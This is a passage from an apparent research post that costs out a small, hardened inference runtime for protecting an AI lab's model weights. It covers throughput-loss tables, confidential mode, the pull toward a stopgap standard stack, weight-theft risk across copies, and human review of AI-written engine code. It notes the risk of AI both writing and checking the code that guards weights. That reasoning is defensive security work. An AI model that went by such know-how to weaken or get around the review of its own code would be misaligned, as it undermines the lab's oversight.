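| 2% | $0.5 million | $5 million | $54 million |
| 5% | $1.4 million | $14 million | $138 million |
| 10% | $2.9 million | $29 million | $292 million |
| 20% | $6.6 million | $66 million | $657 million |
| Break-even with a $15 million team | 36% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

With 10,000 GPUs, a 10% loss of speed costs about twice as much as the team. With 100,000, the lab should care about almost any loss. With 1,000, salaries cost more than the lost speed unless the engine is very slow. Specialists in GPU code may cost far more than $600,000, but doubling the team's cost only raises the break-even loss for 10,000 GPUs to about 10%.

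Confidential mode also reduces throughput with either stack. On 10,000 GPUs, a 3% loss would cost about $8 million a year and a 30% loss about $113 million. Tuning the existing server for confidential mode could save several times what the new team costs, so a lab should probably do that first.

The smaller engine might also be faster. The Llama-70B megakernel has 22% higher throughput than open-source SGLang. With the same gain over its current server, the lab could serve the same traffic with 18% fewer GPUs and save about $47 million, enough to pay the team three times over. But a large lab has probably already tuned its server well beyond SGLang, so it may not gain that much.

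The budget leaves out delay, which could hurt the lab more than any expense it lists. If a new model design has to wait a month while engineers add it to the small engine and approvers review the change, the lab loses a month of sales or research. That gives the lab a strong incentive to serve the model on the standard stack in the meantime, and the stopgap might become permanent.

### What would lower the cost

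Freezing the model architecture helps most with maintenance, because the lab can load new weights without changing the engine or reviewing it again. But the researchers have to give up improvements to the architecture or save them for an occasional new version of the engine.

An internal service also needs fewer features. Employees can accept slower answers, and the service doesn't need public interfaces or support for every kind of file. But research agents may still send it heavy traffic, and they tend to resend long histories, so the lab would probably want to keep prefix caching.

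A lab could reserve the small runtime for its most dangerous models. If those models run on 1,000 GPUs, an engine that loses 20% of throughput costs $6.6 million a year in extra hardware, less than half the cost of the team, so the engineers can choose the simplest code over the fastest. The team adds 57% to the fleet's yearly cost, but that sum is small for a company protecting a model that cost far more to develop.

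This plan works only if the weights stay on the small runtime. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research also need copies, and a thief will go after whichever copy has the weakest protection. The most dangerous model is often also the newest, and the lab will eventually want to sell access to it. Moving it to a large fleet that runs the standard stack would remove most of the protection the small runtime gave it.

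AI-written code makes the engine cheaper to build. Models that can write proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks can presumably write much of an inference engine, adapt it to a new GPU and port security fixes. With their help, a team of 10 might do the work of 25. The smaller team would cost $6 million a year, the same as a 2.2% throughput loss on 10,000 GPUs, so speed would matter even more relative to salaries.

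Somebody still has to review what the AI writes. Five approvers working at the pace assumed earlier, with two of them reading each line, can review about 8,600 lines a week, so a 20,000-line engine would take them more than two weeks, however quickly a model wrote it. If the model then rewrote half the engine for each new GPU or architecture, they would have to read another 10,000 lines each time. AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs can do part of this work, but the lab would then be relying on AI both to write and to check the code that guards the weights. The lab would do better to have its models simplify the engine and keep changes small than to let them add features because code has become easy to write.
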